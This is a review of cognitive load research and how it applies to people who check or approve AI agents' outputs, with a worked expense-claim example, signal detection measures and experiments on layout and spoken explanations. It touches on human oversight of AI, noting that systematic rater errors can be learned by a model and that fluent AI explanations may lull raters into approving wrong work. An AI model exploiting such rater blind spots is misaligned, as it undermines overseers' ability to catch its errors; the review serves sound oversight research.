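# Cognitive load and human checking of AI outputs: spoken words, written explanations and demonstrated actions

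## What raters do, and why working memory limits them

Cognitive load theory is a theory of learning that educational psychologists have developed since the 1980s. It starts from the fact that people can hold and combine only a little new information at once, and researchers use it to test how to arrange text, pictures and speech so that students learn more. People who judge the work of AI systems have the same limit. They look at what a system produced, often alongside its explanation or a recording of its actions, and decide whether to accept it. A layout that helps a student learn may or may not help them catch a mistake.

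Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in steps by operating software, fills in an employee's expense claim from photographs of receipts. A rater, a person who judges whether an AI's output or action is correct or acceptable, must approve the claim before the company pays. The company pays for up to €60 of food a day and no alcohol. The dinner receipt for 14 May shows €56.00, including €12.00 for wine, and the agent has entered €44.00. The lunch receipt for the same day shows €18.50, which the agent has entered in full. Each entry agrees with its receipt, but the claim is wrong because the two meals total €62.50, which is over the daily limit.

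To notice this, the rater has to combine the dinner total, the price of the wine, the rule on alcohol, the amount on the dinner line, the amount for lunch, the date that the two receipts share and the daily limit. If the receipts are in a separate window, the rater must also remember each figure while switching windows. The agent may add a note that it removed the alcohol and compared every amount with its receipt. The note is true, but it takes time to read and doesn't mention the daily limit.

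Developers use judgements of this kind to train models. The Alignment Project, a research programme of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists "systematic human error" among its research problems. AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda says that human judges' stated preferences about a model's outputs become a training signal, and that the judges' limited attention, biases and flawed reasoning can put systematic error into that signal. Random slips tend to cancel out over many ratings, but a mistake that most raters make in the same direction remains, and a model can learn from it. For this problem, AISI assumes that someone could in principle establish the quality of each output, even when it is not immediately discernible, and that the model has more knowledge of the task than the rater. One of its examples is code that judges read without being able to tell whether it will run.

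Other judgements determine whether an action is taken. AISI expects that when automated filters flag something an AI has done, any costly response will eventually need a human's confirmation, and it warns that an auditor who sees almost entirely harmless cases will find it hard to stay attentive. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes real-time oversight of this kind as halting, modifying or overriding single outputs before harm occurs. According to the paper, an overseer needs enough control to intervene and enough understanding to recognise when to do so; cognitive load affects that understanding.

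Coding agents have made this sort of gate routine. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked by default for approval before it ran a command or modified a file (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, 2026). Users approved 97% of these requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic's August 2026 announcement that it had replaced this default on most plans. The percentage alone is weak evidence of how well people checked, because most of the requests were probably safe and a careful reader would have approved most of them too.

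### Working memory, schemas and load

Working memory is the small store in which a person holds and combines information. People lose its contents quickly unless they rehearse them. *Advancing the study of solving linear equations with negative pronumerals*, a paper on algebra teaching, gives George Miller's estimate that it holds about seven units and Nelson Cowan's that it holds about four. The seven items in the meal check would fill working memory on Miller's estimate and exceed its capacity on Cowan's.

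These limits apply to new information. In *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*, Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (2019) hold that working memory has no known limit when it deals with schemas, which are organised units of knowledge retrieved from long-term memory. They take much of the idea from Adriaan de Groot's research on chess, first published in 1946, which traced chess skill to remembered board positions and the best move for each. A fluent reader takes in the word "characteristics" as one item, while someone still learning the alphabet sees a row of separate squiggles. An accounts clerk who has processed thousands of claims may likewise see "two meals against the daily limit" as a single familiar check.

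How demanding a task is therefore depends on both the material and the person. Cognitive load theory expresses this as element interactivity, the number of pieces of information a person must hold in mind together to understand something. Chen, Paas and Sweller (2023), in *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity*, show how to count it. Their example is a student who must solve *a*/*b* = *c* for *a*. They count the symbols in the equation and the goal, then every further step: noticing the denominator *b*, multiplying the left side by *b*, seeing that the right side needs the same treatment, and cancelling. The total is 28 elements for a novice and 1 for someone who knows the procedure.

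A task with many elements can demand little of working memory at any one moment if few of them interact. Learning the symbols of the periodic table is hard work, but a student can learn that Na stands for sodium without thinking about chlorine. Checking an expense claim with forty taxi fares is similar. The rater compares €23.00 on the form with €23.00 on the receipt, forgets both and moves on. Checking the two meals takes more working memory at any one moment, even though there are fewer items.

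Such counts are rough because they depend on the analyst's guess about what a person already knows. Chen and colleagues accept that small differences between counts are unlikely to show up in an experiment, though very large ones do. Most of their examples come from well-structured subjects such as mathematics, and a count for a legal memorandum or an agent's hundred-step run would be even rougher.

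The theory divides the load on working memory by source. Intrinsic load comes from the complexity of the material relative to what the person knows, so it changes only if the task changes or the person learns more. Extraneous load comes from how the material is presented. Chen and colleagues compare a geometry solution printed beside its diagram with the same solution written into the diagram. They estimate about eight interacting elements for the separated version, most of them from searching for the correct angle, and about two for the integrated one. They use this difference to explain the split-attention effect, in which people learn less when they must combine separate sources. Earlier versions of the theory counted germane load as a third kind that added to the total. Sweller and colleagues now use the term for the working memory that a learner devotes to the intrinsic part of the task.

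Both kinds of load use the same working memory, so a poor layout should cause the most trouble when the material is already complex. Moving the receipts next to the form might help a rater check the two meals but make almost no difference to checking the taxi fares.

### How researchers measure load, and what the measures miss

The most common way to measure cognitive load is to ask people to rate it. Fred Paas introduced a single question about mental effort in 1992, with answers from 1 (very, very low) to 9 (very, very high). Sweller and colleagues value it because it is simple and picks up small differences. But it gives only one overall figure, so researchers can't easily tell whether the effort went into the problem or into a bad layout. Wording and timing also matter. Some researchers ask about difficulty instead of effort, and a single rating at the end of a phase is higher than the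 average of ratings made after each task. Some questionnaires try to measure intrinsic and extraneous load separately, and Sweller and colleagues call the early results promising.

Studies of people working with computers more often use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. *Processing and analysis of portable EEG data for cognitive load assessment* describes two ways to score it. One is a plain average of the six ratings, and the other weights them by the person's choices in fifteen pairwise comparisons of which dimension mattered more. Either score can rise because a task is annoying or rushed. In the review *The Validity of Physiological Measures to Identify Differences in Intrinsic Cognitive Load*, all twelve studies that used the index merged the six ratings into one score,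 though many also looked at them separately. The performance rating is a particular weakness when the task is checking work, because a rater who overlooked the daily limit does not know it and may report having done well.

Experimenters can also measure load without asking for an opinion, by giving the person a simple second task alongside the main one, such as tapping a steady rhythm with one foot. They take a faltering rhythm as a sign that the main task is using up working memory. But the tapping adds load of its own, which may disturb what the experimenter wants to observe, and the method cannot distinguish intrinsic from extraneous load. Bodily measures such as pupil size also have limits. Sweller and colleagues cite a study in which pupils widened with load in young adults but not in old ones. Some researchers combine methods. *Using a 360° Virtual Reality or 2D Video to Learn History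 Taking*, a trial with medical students, used Paas's scale, NASA-TLX, a second task and heart-rate monitoring.

No combination of these shows whether a rater was right. *Effects of Individual Differences in Working Memory on Plan Presentational Choices* treats self-reports only as a supplement to performance measures, and notes that people under heavy load misjudge how long a task took. Sweller and colleagues report that students who find a text easy to read tend to overrate their understanding of it. Similarly, a fluent AI explanation could lower a rater's effort score simply because the rater stopped checking.

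### Two meanings of "verbal"

A "verbal explanation" can mean an explanation in words rather than a picture or demonstration, or one that is spoken rather than written. The modality effect, one of the theory's best-known findings, is that people learn better when they hear the words that accompany a picture than when they read them. It concerns only the difference between spoken and written words. Because the picture is there in both conditions, these experiments cannot show whether a rater would do better with an agent's reasons or with a recording of what the agent did.

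The two contrasts combine to give six displays, which the table shows for the expense claim. The rater always has the finished form and the receipts as well.

| | Actions not shown | Actions shown |
|---|---|---|
| **No words** | Nothing further | A silent screen recording of the agent opening receipts and typing amounts |
| **Written words** | A note giving the agent's reasons | The recording with the reasons as text beside it |
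| **Spoken words** | The same reasons read aloud | The recording with the reasons as a spoken commentary |

The modality effect applies to the comparison between written and spoken words, in the right-hand column. Comparing an explanation with a demonstration means comparing a note alone with a recording alone, and these differ in content as well as form. The note might give the agent's reason for leaving out the wine, while the recording might show that the agent never opened the page with the daily limit. Real products don't always fit neatly into the grid. Some print and speak the same words at once, and an agent's trace, the record of its steps, often mixes its own commentary with evidence of what it did.

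### Detection rate, false-alarm rate and sensitivity

Comparing these displays requires measuring how well people check outputs. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that a rater marks as wrong, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs marked as wrong. Neither rate alone shows how well a rater checks, since someone who marks every output as wrong has a perfect detection rate.

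Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, combines the two. In its picture every output gives the rater some impression of wrongness. Wrong outputs give a stronger impression on average, but the two sets of impressions overlap. The rater rejects an output when the impression passes a threshold, called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impression from wrong outputs and the average impression from correct ones, in units of their standard deviation. A d′ of 0 means that the rater cannot tell them apart. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas, where *H* is the detection rate, *F* the false-alarm rate, and *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve:

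d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The second quantity, *c*, measures where the rater's criterion lies. When the task is to spot wrong outputs, a negative *c* means the rater leans towards rejecting outputs, and a positive *c* means the rater leans towards accepting them.

Take two raters, Ana and Ben, who each check 200 expense claims, of which 100 are wrong.

| | Ana | Ben |
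|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims rejected | 90 of 100 | 65 of 100 |
| Correct claims rejected | 30 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| d′ | 1.81 | 2.03 |
| *c* | −0.38 | +0.63 |

Ana and Ben are each right 160 times. Ben is somewhat better at telling wrong claims from correct ones, but he lets 35 wrong claims through where Ana lets through 10, because he needs more evidence before he rejects a claim. If he kept his sensitivity and adopted Ana's threshold, he would catch about 92 of the wrong claims and reject about 26 of the correct ones, doing better than Ana on both counts. Ben shows more overreliance, which means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong, but a clearer display is not the obvious remedy for him. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a similar case in factories. Quality inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, usually because their threshold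 for rejecting an item has changed. The remedies based on this diagnosis would not work if the inspectors had instead become worse at telling faulty items from sound ones.

Accuracy is even more misleading when errors are rare. If only 100 of 2,000 claims are wrong and both raters keep the same rates, Ana's accuracy falls to 71% and Ben's rises to 93.5%. A colleague who approves every claim without checking it would be 95% accurate but detect no errors.

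d′ has weaknesses of its own. It is independent of the criterion only if both sets of impressions follow normal curves with equal spread, and simple accept-or-reject judgements cannot test that; graded ratings of confidence can. If a rater catches every error or raises no false alarm, the formula also produces an infinite value. Studies that show each person only a handful of wrong outputs run into this easily. One common repair adds 0.5 to the counts of detections and false alarms, and 1 to the numbers of wrong and correct outputs, before working out the rates.

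Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied this framework to the oversight of AI, and Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, use it to model checking tasks in tests of how well people work with an AI assistant. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a case in which using the framework changed the result. They gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups, but the criterion did. People who saw the AI's recommendation needed less evidence before they said that a theme was there. The criterion shifted by 0.19 when they saw only a recommendation and by 0.34 when they also saw an explanation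 and cues about uncertainty. People who could explore the evidence with the AI's help, but received no recommendation, kept roughly the same threshold as those who worked alone. Each person judged only 20 puzzles, which makes individual estimates of d′ noisy, and they were looking for a theme in a word puzzle, not an error by the AI.

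## Experiments with students on layout and spoken words

Educational psychologists discovered the split-attention effect while trying to explain why worked examples succeeded in algebra but failed in geometry. A worked example is a problem printed with its full solution, which students study instead of solving the problem themselves. Sweller (2016), in *Story of a Research Program*, recalls that students in his group's algebra experiments learned more from worked examples than from solving the same problems. The group found no significant difference with geometry and physics, and needed several years to see why. Students can read an algebra solution straight down the page because each line follows from the one above, but with a geometry solution they have to keep looking at a diagram as they read.

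### Solution steps beside a diagram and inside it

Sweller and colleagues gave a short example in a 1998 review of the theory. A triangle ABC has an angle of 55° at A and one of 45° at C. Two of its sides extend past B to form angle DBE, which the student has to find. The solution is two lines of text under the diagram. One line subtracts angles BAC and BCA from 180°, the sum of the angles in a triangle, to get 80° for angle ABC. The other gives angle DBE as 80° too, because it is vertically opposite angle ABC.

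These lines name an angle five times, and each time the student has to search the diagram for it. To find angle BCA, the student keeps the three letters in mind, looks for C, checks that the lines from it lead to B and A, and then returns to the right place in the text. By then the student is also remembering the positions of the two angles found earlier, the rule about 180° and a half-finished subtraction. That is roughly five items at once, and Cowan estimates that working memory holds four. The rule and the subtraction are part of the geometry, but the student has to remember the letters and the two positions only because of the layout.

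Ayres and Sweller, in *The Split-Attention Principle in Multimedia Learning*, describe how to integrate a solution of this kind into the diagram by placing each step at the angle it concerns and numbering the steps in order. Here the subtraction would appear at B inside the triangle and the final 80° in angle DBE. The student no longer has to look up any names, but still has to see that three angles belong to one triangle and that two straight lines cross at B, which is what the lesson is meant to teach.

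Rohani Tarmizi and Sweller tested this explanation in experiments published in 1988. In the early experiments, students who studied examples in the usual layout did no better than students who practised by solving problems. For the last two experiments, Tarmizi and Sweller wrote the solutions into the diagrams. Students who studied these integrated examples made fewer errors and solved problems faster than those who had practised by solving problems. According to Sweller and colleagues, these students also outperformed those who studied examples in the usual layout.

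### Texts, manuals and screens

The same remedy worked without a diagram. Mark Ward and Sweller (1990) used physics problems such as finding the acceleration of a vehicle that starts from rest and reaches 40 m/s after 20 seconds. The usual solution lists the values of *u*, *v* and *t* under the question, then the formula, then the arithmetic. Ward and Sweller put each symbol directly after the quantity it stood for and added the calculation at that point in the text. Students learned more from this version than from the usual layout or from solving problems. In the same year, Sweller, Paul Chandler and two colleagues merged two texts about programming machine tools into one. Students given the merged text studied for less time and scored higher on the test that followed.

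Chandler and Sweller found the effect again in lessons on electrical circuits (1991) and in the layout of scientific reports (1992). The 1991 experiments also showed that moving two sources together helps only when neither makes sense without the other. One lesson explained blood circulation with a diagram of the heart and sentences that repeated what the diagram's arrows already showed, such as that blood from the lungs enters the left atrium. Students learned best without the sentences. The receipts and the expense form meet the condition, since a rater can't judge the form without the receipts. The agent's note that it compared every amount with its receipt may not meet it.

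Some experiments on software lessons used a set-up close to a rater's, with one source on a screen and another beside it. Sweller and Chandler (1994) taught students to use a package for computer-aided design and manufacture. Some students had a manual and a computer to practise on, while others had only a manual with the instructions placed inside pictures of the screen and keyboard. The students without a computer did better on the later test, even though it included using the equipment. Narciso Cerpa, Chandler and Sweller (1996) then tested whether paper was simply better than a screen by putting spreadsheet instructions into the software itself. Students who worked entirely on the screen outperformed students who had a manual and a computer on questions about creating a formula, which has many interacting elements, but not on questions about selecting a row.

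In their 1998 review, Sweller and colleagues cite these 1994 software results as evidence for both the split-attention effect and the redundancy effect, in which people learn less because they receive the same information twice. The two interpretations lead to different advice, since a designer would move split sources together but remove a redundant one.

Richard Mayer, an American psychologist, and three colleagues (1995) gave students a 600-word text about lightning with five illustrations, placed either beside the matching paragraphs or in a separate booklet. Students with the illustrations beside the text solved more problems afterwards, but only if they had known little about the weather beforehand. Only the illustrations beside the text had labels and captions, so the distance between text and illustrations may not explain the whole difference.

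Roodenrys, Agostinho and colleagues (2012), in *Managing One's Own Cognitive Load when Evidence of Split Attention is Present*, gave 86 trainee teachers ten minutes with a large sheet about a theory of child development, which describes a child's surroundings as nested systems. One group had the text beside the diagram and another had the same text inside it. The test asked them to recall the parts of the diagram and then apply the theory, for example by deciding which system was involved when a local homework centre closed. The group with the text inside the diagram did better on recall and on the harder application questions.

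A third group in this experiment got the separated sheet plus instructions to circle each block of text, draw an arrow from it to its place in the diagram, and number it. These students recalled no more than students with the separated sheet alone, but they did better on both the easier and the harder application questions. People can apparently make up for some of the harm of a bad layout if someone shows them how. A rater who can't change the review software could do something similar by numbering each receipt and writing that number next to the matching line of the form.

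### Words that come before or after the pictures

Sources of information can be separated in time as well as in space. Baggett (1984) showed college students a film with its voice-over in sync with the pictures, or 7, 14 or 21 seconds ahead or behind. Students remembered most when the voice-over was in sync or 7 seconds late. They remembered less when it was even 7 seconds early. It seems easier to hear about something one has just seen than to remember a description until the thing appears. If this also holds for raters, commentary that announces each of an agent's steps well before it appears on the screen would be a poor choice.

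Mayer and Anderson (1992) found an even larger disadvantage when students heard the whole explanation before or after a silent animation. These students solved later problems no better than students who had received no lesson. How much students hear at once seems to matter. Roxana Moreno and Mayer (1999) divided a lesson on lightning into 16 short pieces and alternated a line or two of narration with a little animation. These students did almost as well as students who had the words and pictures together, presumably because they never had to remember much at a time.

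### The size and cause of the split-attention effect

A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments, usually expresses an effect as the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. Ayres and Sweller report that Ginns (2006) combined more than 50 studies of the split-attention effect and found a difference of 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal curve, the average student with an integrated layout would outscore about 80% of students given the same content in a separated layout. A later meta-analysis by Noah Schroeder and Ada Cenkci (2018) also supports the effect.

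There is much less evidence for cognitive load theory's explanation that integrated layouts work by reducing extraneous load. Schroeder and Cenkci (2020), in *Do Measures of Cognitive Load Explain the Spatial Split-Attention Principle*, reviewed 41 comparisons in which researchers had measured load. They found no compelling evidence that an integrated layout changed any of the measures. Roodenrys and colleagues also found no significant difference in rated effort between their groups. Schroeder and Cenkci suggest that an integrated layout may instead encourage students to connect the words with the picture. It is also possible that load does fall but the measures, mostly ratings, are too crude to detect it.

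Distance by itself may not be the problem either. In one of the three experiments in *The cognitive basis for the split-attention effect*, people combined two pictures while doing a visual memory task, and they did worse on the memory task when the pictures were further apart. In another, people took longer to combine a picture with a written text when the two were further apart, but did no worse on the second task. In the last experiment, which used realistic lessons, students whose text and pictures were separate moved their eyes between them less often than students with an integrated version, but learned as much.

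The most relevant experiment on distance for raters did not require participants to learn anything. Bauhoff, Huff and Schwan (2012) asked people to find the differences between two pictures of a mechanical clock. As the researchers moved the pictures apart, people looked back and forth less often and spent longer on each picture before switching. Ayres and Sweller relay the interpretation that people were memorising larger chunks so that they could switch less often. A rater with receipts in another window might similarly read several amounts from a receipt before switching to the form, with a greater chance of mixing them up. The experiment shows that distance changes how people compare two sources, but a rater also needs to know whether that change makes checking slower, less accurate or both.

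### Hearing the words instead of reading them

A designer who can't put the words into the picture can also avoid split attention by having them spoken. Seyed Mousavi discovered this version of the modality effect as a doctoral student. Mousavi, Low and Sweller (1995) gave students geometry examples like the one about angle DBE. Some students heard the solution steps while they looked at the diagram, and others read the steps. Across six experiments the results favoured speech, and students who had listened needed less time to solve later problems.

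Sharon Tindall-Ford, Chandler and Sweller (1997) repeated the comparison with lessons in electrical engineering and varied how complicated the material was. Speech helped only with material that had many interacting elements. Students also reported more mental effort when they read than when they listened, but only with that material. This is one of the few results in which learning scores and load ratings change together as the theory predicts.

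A student who hears "angle ABC" still has to find it on the diagram, and has no text to go back to if the search takes too long. Jeung, Chandler and Sweller (1997) examined this problem in three geometry experiments in *The role of visual indicators in dual sensory mode instruction*. Sweller concludes from their work that it helps to mark the part of the picture the speech refers to. Marking can also help with written text. In an experiment by Slava Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller (1999), students clicked on a passage about an electrical circuit and the matching parts of the diagram changed colour. They learned more than students who had the same text below an ordinary diagram. In another experiment in the same paper, *Managing Split-attention and Redundancy in Multimedia Instruction*, speech alone was better than written text, but speech and text together were not.

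Mayer and Moreno (1998) found the modality effect with moving pictures. Students watched an animation of how lightning forms and either heard the explanation or read it on the screen. The listeners scored higher on tests of retention, transfer and matching words to parts of the pictures. Moreno and Mayer (1999) also compared text near the relevant part of the animation with text at the bottom of the screen. Students learned more from the nearby text than from the distant text, but they learned most from narration.

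Early estimates of the modality effect were almost as large as those for split attention. Ginns (2005) combined 43 effects and found an advantage for speech of 0.72, according to *Modality and multimedia*, a research summary from the Australian Catholic University. Reinwein (2012) reanalysed 86 effects and put the advantage at 0.20 after correcting for results that may have gone unpublished. A later meta-analysis of 91 studies found advantages close to Reinwein's, at 0.24 on retention tests and 0.25 on transfer tests, with more than 6,000 people for each. The average listener would outscore about 76% of readers on Ginns's estimate and about 58% to 60% on the later ones, where 50% would mean no advantage.

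The lower estimates better indicate what a designer could expect from adding a voice to any given lesson. But they are averages over very different conditions, and speech may still help a good deal in some of them. Hendrick's *Which Multimedia Strategies Actually Improve Learning?* describes a recent meta-analysis of Mayer's own studies from 1990 to 2022, in which spoken words were among the more reliable improvements when students could not control the pace.

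### What the students had to do

In nearly all these experiments, students studied a lesson and then took a test without it. Retention questions measured how much they remembered, and transfer questions measured whether they could apply the material to a new problem. Some experiments also recorded how long students took to study or to solve the later problems. A rater, by contrast, can see the material while making a decision and may never need it again. Transfer and solution time are probably closer to a rater's work than retention is, because they depend on understanding how the parts of the material relate.

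Even within learning, an advantage on one kind of question may hide a disadvantage on another. *Focus of attention and choice of text modality in multimedia learning* summarises earlier research in which people who listened to longer texts concentrated on the main points, while readers took in more of the details. Listening would therefore be a poor choice for someone checking an expense claim, where the error may be in a single amount, and a test of general understanding would not reveal this disadvantage.

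Confidence can also rise more than performance does. ACU's summary includes a meta-analysis by Hu and colleagues (2021) of 51 studies of multimedia materials in problem solving. The materials improved accuracy by 0.32 and people's certainty about their answers by 0.74. The studies were not specifically about spoken words, but the gap suggests that how sure raters feel when they use a review screen may be a poor measure of how well it works.

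### Extra capacity or free eyes

Cognitive load theorists explain the modality effect with psychologist Alan Baddeley's model of working memory. In this model, one store, the phonological loop, holds words as sounds, and another, the visuospatial sketchpad, holds images and positions. Sweller and colleagues reason that a diagram with written text fills the visual store while the phonological loop still has spare capacity. Spoken text spreads the load over both stores, so a person can hold more. They don't expect capacity to double, since the two stores are only partly independent.

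Baddeley's own model creates a difficulty for this explanation. Readers convert written words into inner speech, so written words end up in the phonological loop just as spoken words do. Written text should then leave the visual store free for the diagram. Ralf Rummer, Judith Schweppe, Katharina Scheiter and Peter Gerjets made this objection in 2008, and they re-examine the standard advice in *Reconsidering the Modality Principle in Multimedia Learning*.

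A simpler account is that people can't read and look at a picture at the same time. A student reading a caption may miss part of the animation, while a student listening can watch all of it. On this view, speech helps by leaving the eyes free and adds nothing to working memory.

Most of the experiments fit both accounts, because the people who read also had to divide their gaze. The higher effort ratings that Tindall-Ford and colleagues collected could come from a crowded visual store or from the nuisance of looking back and forth. Adding a second task during the lesson doesn't distinguish the accounts either. The two studies in *Methodological constraints for detecting the modality effect* (2011) used response times to measure load. One found no difference between spoken and written text, and the other favoured speech. If a second task also needs the eyes, either account would predict slow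 responses.

Presenting the words and the picture one after the other is a better test, because readers then miss none of the picture while they read. If speech still helps, the reason can't be that it leaves the eyes free to look at the picture. Moreno and Mayer (1999) included such conditions in their second lightning experiment, and narration still had an advantage over text. That result favours the idea of two stores.

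In *The Perceptual Basis of the Modality Effect in Multimedia Learning*, Rummer, Schweppe and colleagues (2011) tested people's memory for texts and pictures separately. They presented the texts and pictures together, one after the other, or the texts alone. People recognised the pictures better with spoken text only when the two had appeared together, as expected if listening leaves the eyes free to look at the picture. People also remembered spoken text better than written text in all three conditions, but only the part they had heard most recently. The researchers attribute this to sensory memory, which briefly retains the sound of the last words. Psychologists have long known of a similar advantage for the last item or two in a spoken list. Sensory memory could explain the benefit of narration that Moreno and Mayer found without assuming extra working memory capacity, at least if their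 tests depended on recently heard sentences.

In *Where did the modality principle in multimedia learning go?* (2011), Tabbers and van der Spoel tested the idea that speech and text burden working memory differently, and twice failed to find the modality effect. In the first experiment, 60 people studied Mayer and Moreno's lightning lesson with either narration or on-screen text. If the groups were equal in size, the experiment had roughly an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.74, about what Ginns had estimated, but would usually miss one of 0.2. The result is therefore evidence against a large, general benefit from narration, but it can't show that there is no benefit.

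The modality effect seems to arise mainly because listening leaves the eyes free, with a small contribution from the lingering sound of the last words. The evidence that speech adds working memory capacity is weaker, because the experiments that seem to support it have other explanations. The difference matters when designing a screen for raters. If speech added capacity, reading the agent's reasons aloud should help with any claim complicated enough to strain working memory, even when the rater has unlimited time to look at a still form. If speech mainly frees the eyes, it should help when the rater has to watch something that moves. For example, a rater who reads captions under a recording might miss that the agent never opened the page with the daily limit, while one who listens is more likely to notice. With a still form and a written note, the rater can read first and look afterwards,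 so a voice should make little difference.

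## Experiments in which the advantages shrink or reverse

If speech helps mainly because it leaves the eyes free, it should help less when people have time to read first and look afterwards. In many of the early experiments they did not have that time, because the researchers showed each screen only for as long as the narration lasted. Students who were given written text had to read it and study the picture in the time that other students spent listening while they looked at it.

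### Who sets the pace

In *Multimedia instructions and cognitive load theory* (Tabbers, Martens and van Merriënboer, 2004), 111 education students in Ghent took a web lesson of about an hour on how to design a training programme. The lesson had eleven diagrams, each with an explanation divided into fragments of one to four sentences. Some students read the fragments above the diagram and others heard them through headphones. All of them set their own pace by clicking forwards or back, and the listeners could replay a fragment as often as they liked.

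The readers scored higher than the listeners on both tests. They averaged 32.8 out of 50 against 29.4 on the retention test, and 21.9 out of 40 against 19.0 on the transfer test, which asked them to plan training for a new skill. These gaps are about 0.67 and 0.47 standard deviations. The first is nearly as large as the advantage Ginns had estimated for speech, but in the opposite direction. The readers also finished sooner, after 48 minutes instead of 57, partly because the listeners' sound files downloaded slowly.

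Tabbers and colleagues think pacing is the most likely cause. A reader with enough time can reread a phrase, skip one that is already clear and look at the diagram in between, while a listener has to take the words in order at the speaker's speed. But this lesson also differed from earlier ones in its length, subject and classroom setting, so the experiment can't show that pacing made the difference.

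*The modality effect in multimedia instructions* (Tabbers, Martens and van Merriënboer, 2001) gives better evidence because it compares the two kinds of pacing directly. It used much the same lesson, but the lesson advanced automatically at the speed of the narration for half the students, while the other half controlled the pace. With automatic pacing, listeners scored 63% on the transfer test and readers scored 51%. When students controlled the pace, listeners again scored 63%, but readers scored 64%. Those readers spent about five minutes longer on the diagrams than the automatic version allowed, and the extra time seems to have been enough for them to match the listeners.

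In a further experiment with 94 students, the researchers doubled the time for each fragment in the automatic version. Speech had an advantage on the transfer test only at the normal speed. Listeners reported less effort than readers overall (3.9 against 4.4 on Paas's nine-point scale), and this difference did not depend on the pace. Lower effort ratings therefore did not reliably go with better learning.

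Learners have also done better with written text in other lessons. In *The modality effect tested in children in a user-paced multimedia environment* (2010), 80 children in their last year of primary school viewed pictures with either speech or text at their own pace. The children who read did better on retention straight after the lesson and on transfer a day later. Albus and Seufert (2023) report another reversal in *The modality effect reverses in a virtual reality learning environment*.

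*Visual text or narration?* (Wang, Xie and Li, 2016) pooled 91 studies and found no such reversal in the combined results. The overall advantage of speech was about a quarter of a standard deviation, but speech helped mainly in lessons with a fixed pace, by 0.43 on retention and 0.44 on transfer. The safest reading is that letting learners control the pace removes most of the benefit of speech and sometimes, but not generally, gives text a lead.

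Even a fixed pace doesn't guarantee an advantage for speech. The second experiment in *Where did the modality principle in multimedia learning go?* varied the speed of the lightning animation and whether the words were spoken or written. The researchers expected narration to help more at the faster speed, where readers have less time to look at the pictures. They found no differences between conditions on any measure among the 70 participants.

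Pacing matters less when there is no picture to look at. Clinton-Lisell (2021) combined 46 studies, with 4,687 participants, that compared reading a text with listening to it. Overall, comprehension did not differ reliably between the two. Reading had a small advantage when readers set their own pace (effect size 0.13) and a larger one on questions that required inferences (0.36). It had no advantage on questions about what the text stated outright.

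### Long passages of speech

Spoken words disappear once said, so listeners have to keep any earlier phrase they need in working memory while they take in the next one. As a result, people learn less when speech or moving pictures disappear before they have processed them. Cognitive load theorists call this the transient information effect.

Leahy and Sweller (2015), in *Cognitive load theory and the effects of transient information on the modality effect*, illustrate this with a lesson on contour maps. A pupil looking at the map can easily remember that one centimetre equals 1,000 metres. It is much harder to remember a spoken sentence that defines two heights, subtracts one from the other and then introduces the horizontal distance between two points. If the sentence is written down, the pupil can read about the heights, find them on the map, and then read about the distance.

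*Cognitive load theory, modality of presentation and the transient information effect* (2011) reports experiments with primary school pupils who were learning to read a temperature graph. In the first experiment, 24 pupils either read or heard an explanation, and those who read it did better. The second experiment, with 64 pupils, used shorter versions of both the written and spoken explanations, and those who listened did better.

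In the 2015 experiments, Leahy and Sweller tested teenage boys at two Sydney schools, using the contour maps. Every group had 663 seconds, and the slides changed automatically. The long version had nine slides with an average of 52 words each. Leahy and Sweller divided this material into 29 slides of about 15 words for the first experiment and 46 slides of about 13 words for the second. The table gives the average test scores out of 10.

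| | Spoken words | Written words |
|---|---|---|
| **First experiment (71 pupils), long passages** | 2.57 | 5.05 |
| **First experiment, short passages** | 5.55 | 5.50 |
| **Second experiment (100 pupils), long passages** | 4.08 | 5.18 |
| **Second experiment, very short passages** | 7.53 | 5.52 |

Listeners did worse than readers on long passages in both experiments, but the difference was statistically significant only in the first. Speech had a clear advantage only with the very short passages. Difficulty ratings supported the explanation in the first experiment, where pupils rated the long spoken lesson harder than the long written one (5.57 against 3.85 on a seven-point scale). In the second experiment, listeners' and readers' ratings did not differ significantly, and Leahy and Sweller say they have no adequate explanation for this.

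The very short version contained 604 words and the long version 470, in the same total time, so pupils had 1.10 seconds per word with very short passages and 1.41 with long ones. Readers had less time per word in the condition where speech worked better, which could account for some of the result. But the experiments do show that speech can work less well than text even when pupils cannot control the pace, which an explanation based only on reading time would not predict.

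### The same words twice

The redundancy effect gives reason to expect that showing words while reading them aloud will work less well than using one format alone. Whether the effect appears depends a good deal on whether the alternative is text alone or speech alone.

Adding written text to speech usually helps learning, probably because the text stays available after the words have been spoken. Adesope and Nesbit (2012), in *Verbal Redundancy in Multimedia Learning Environments*, found this benefit in a meta-analysis of 57 studies, according to a later summary by Arima, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Verbal Redundancy Effect by Adding Narration to Written Text*. Trypke, Stebner and Wirth (2023), in *Two types of redundancy in multimedia learning*, list several experiments with the same result. But when there is also a diagram or animation to watch, written text that repeats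 the narration tends to hinder learning because it draws the eyes away from the graphic.

The results are less consistent when researchers add speech to text that people can already read. Diao and Sweller (2007) found that foreign-language readers understood a text less well when they heard it read aloud as they read. Gerjets and colleagues (2009) also found that students learned more from text alone, but Knoop-van Campen and colleagues (2018) found no difference among the children they tested.

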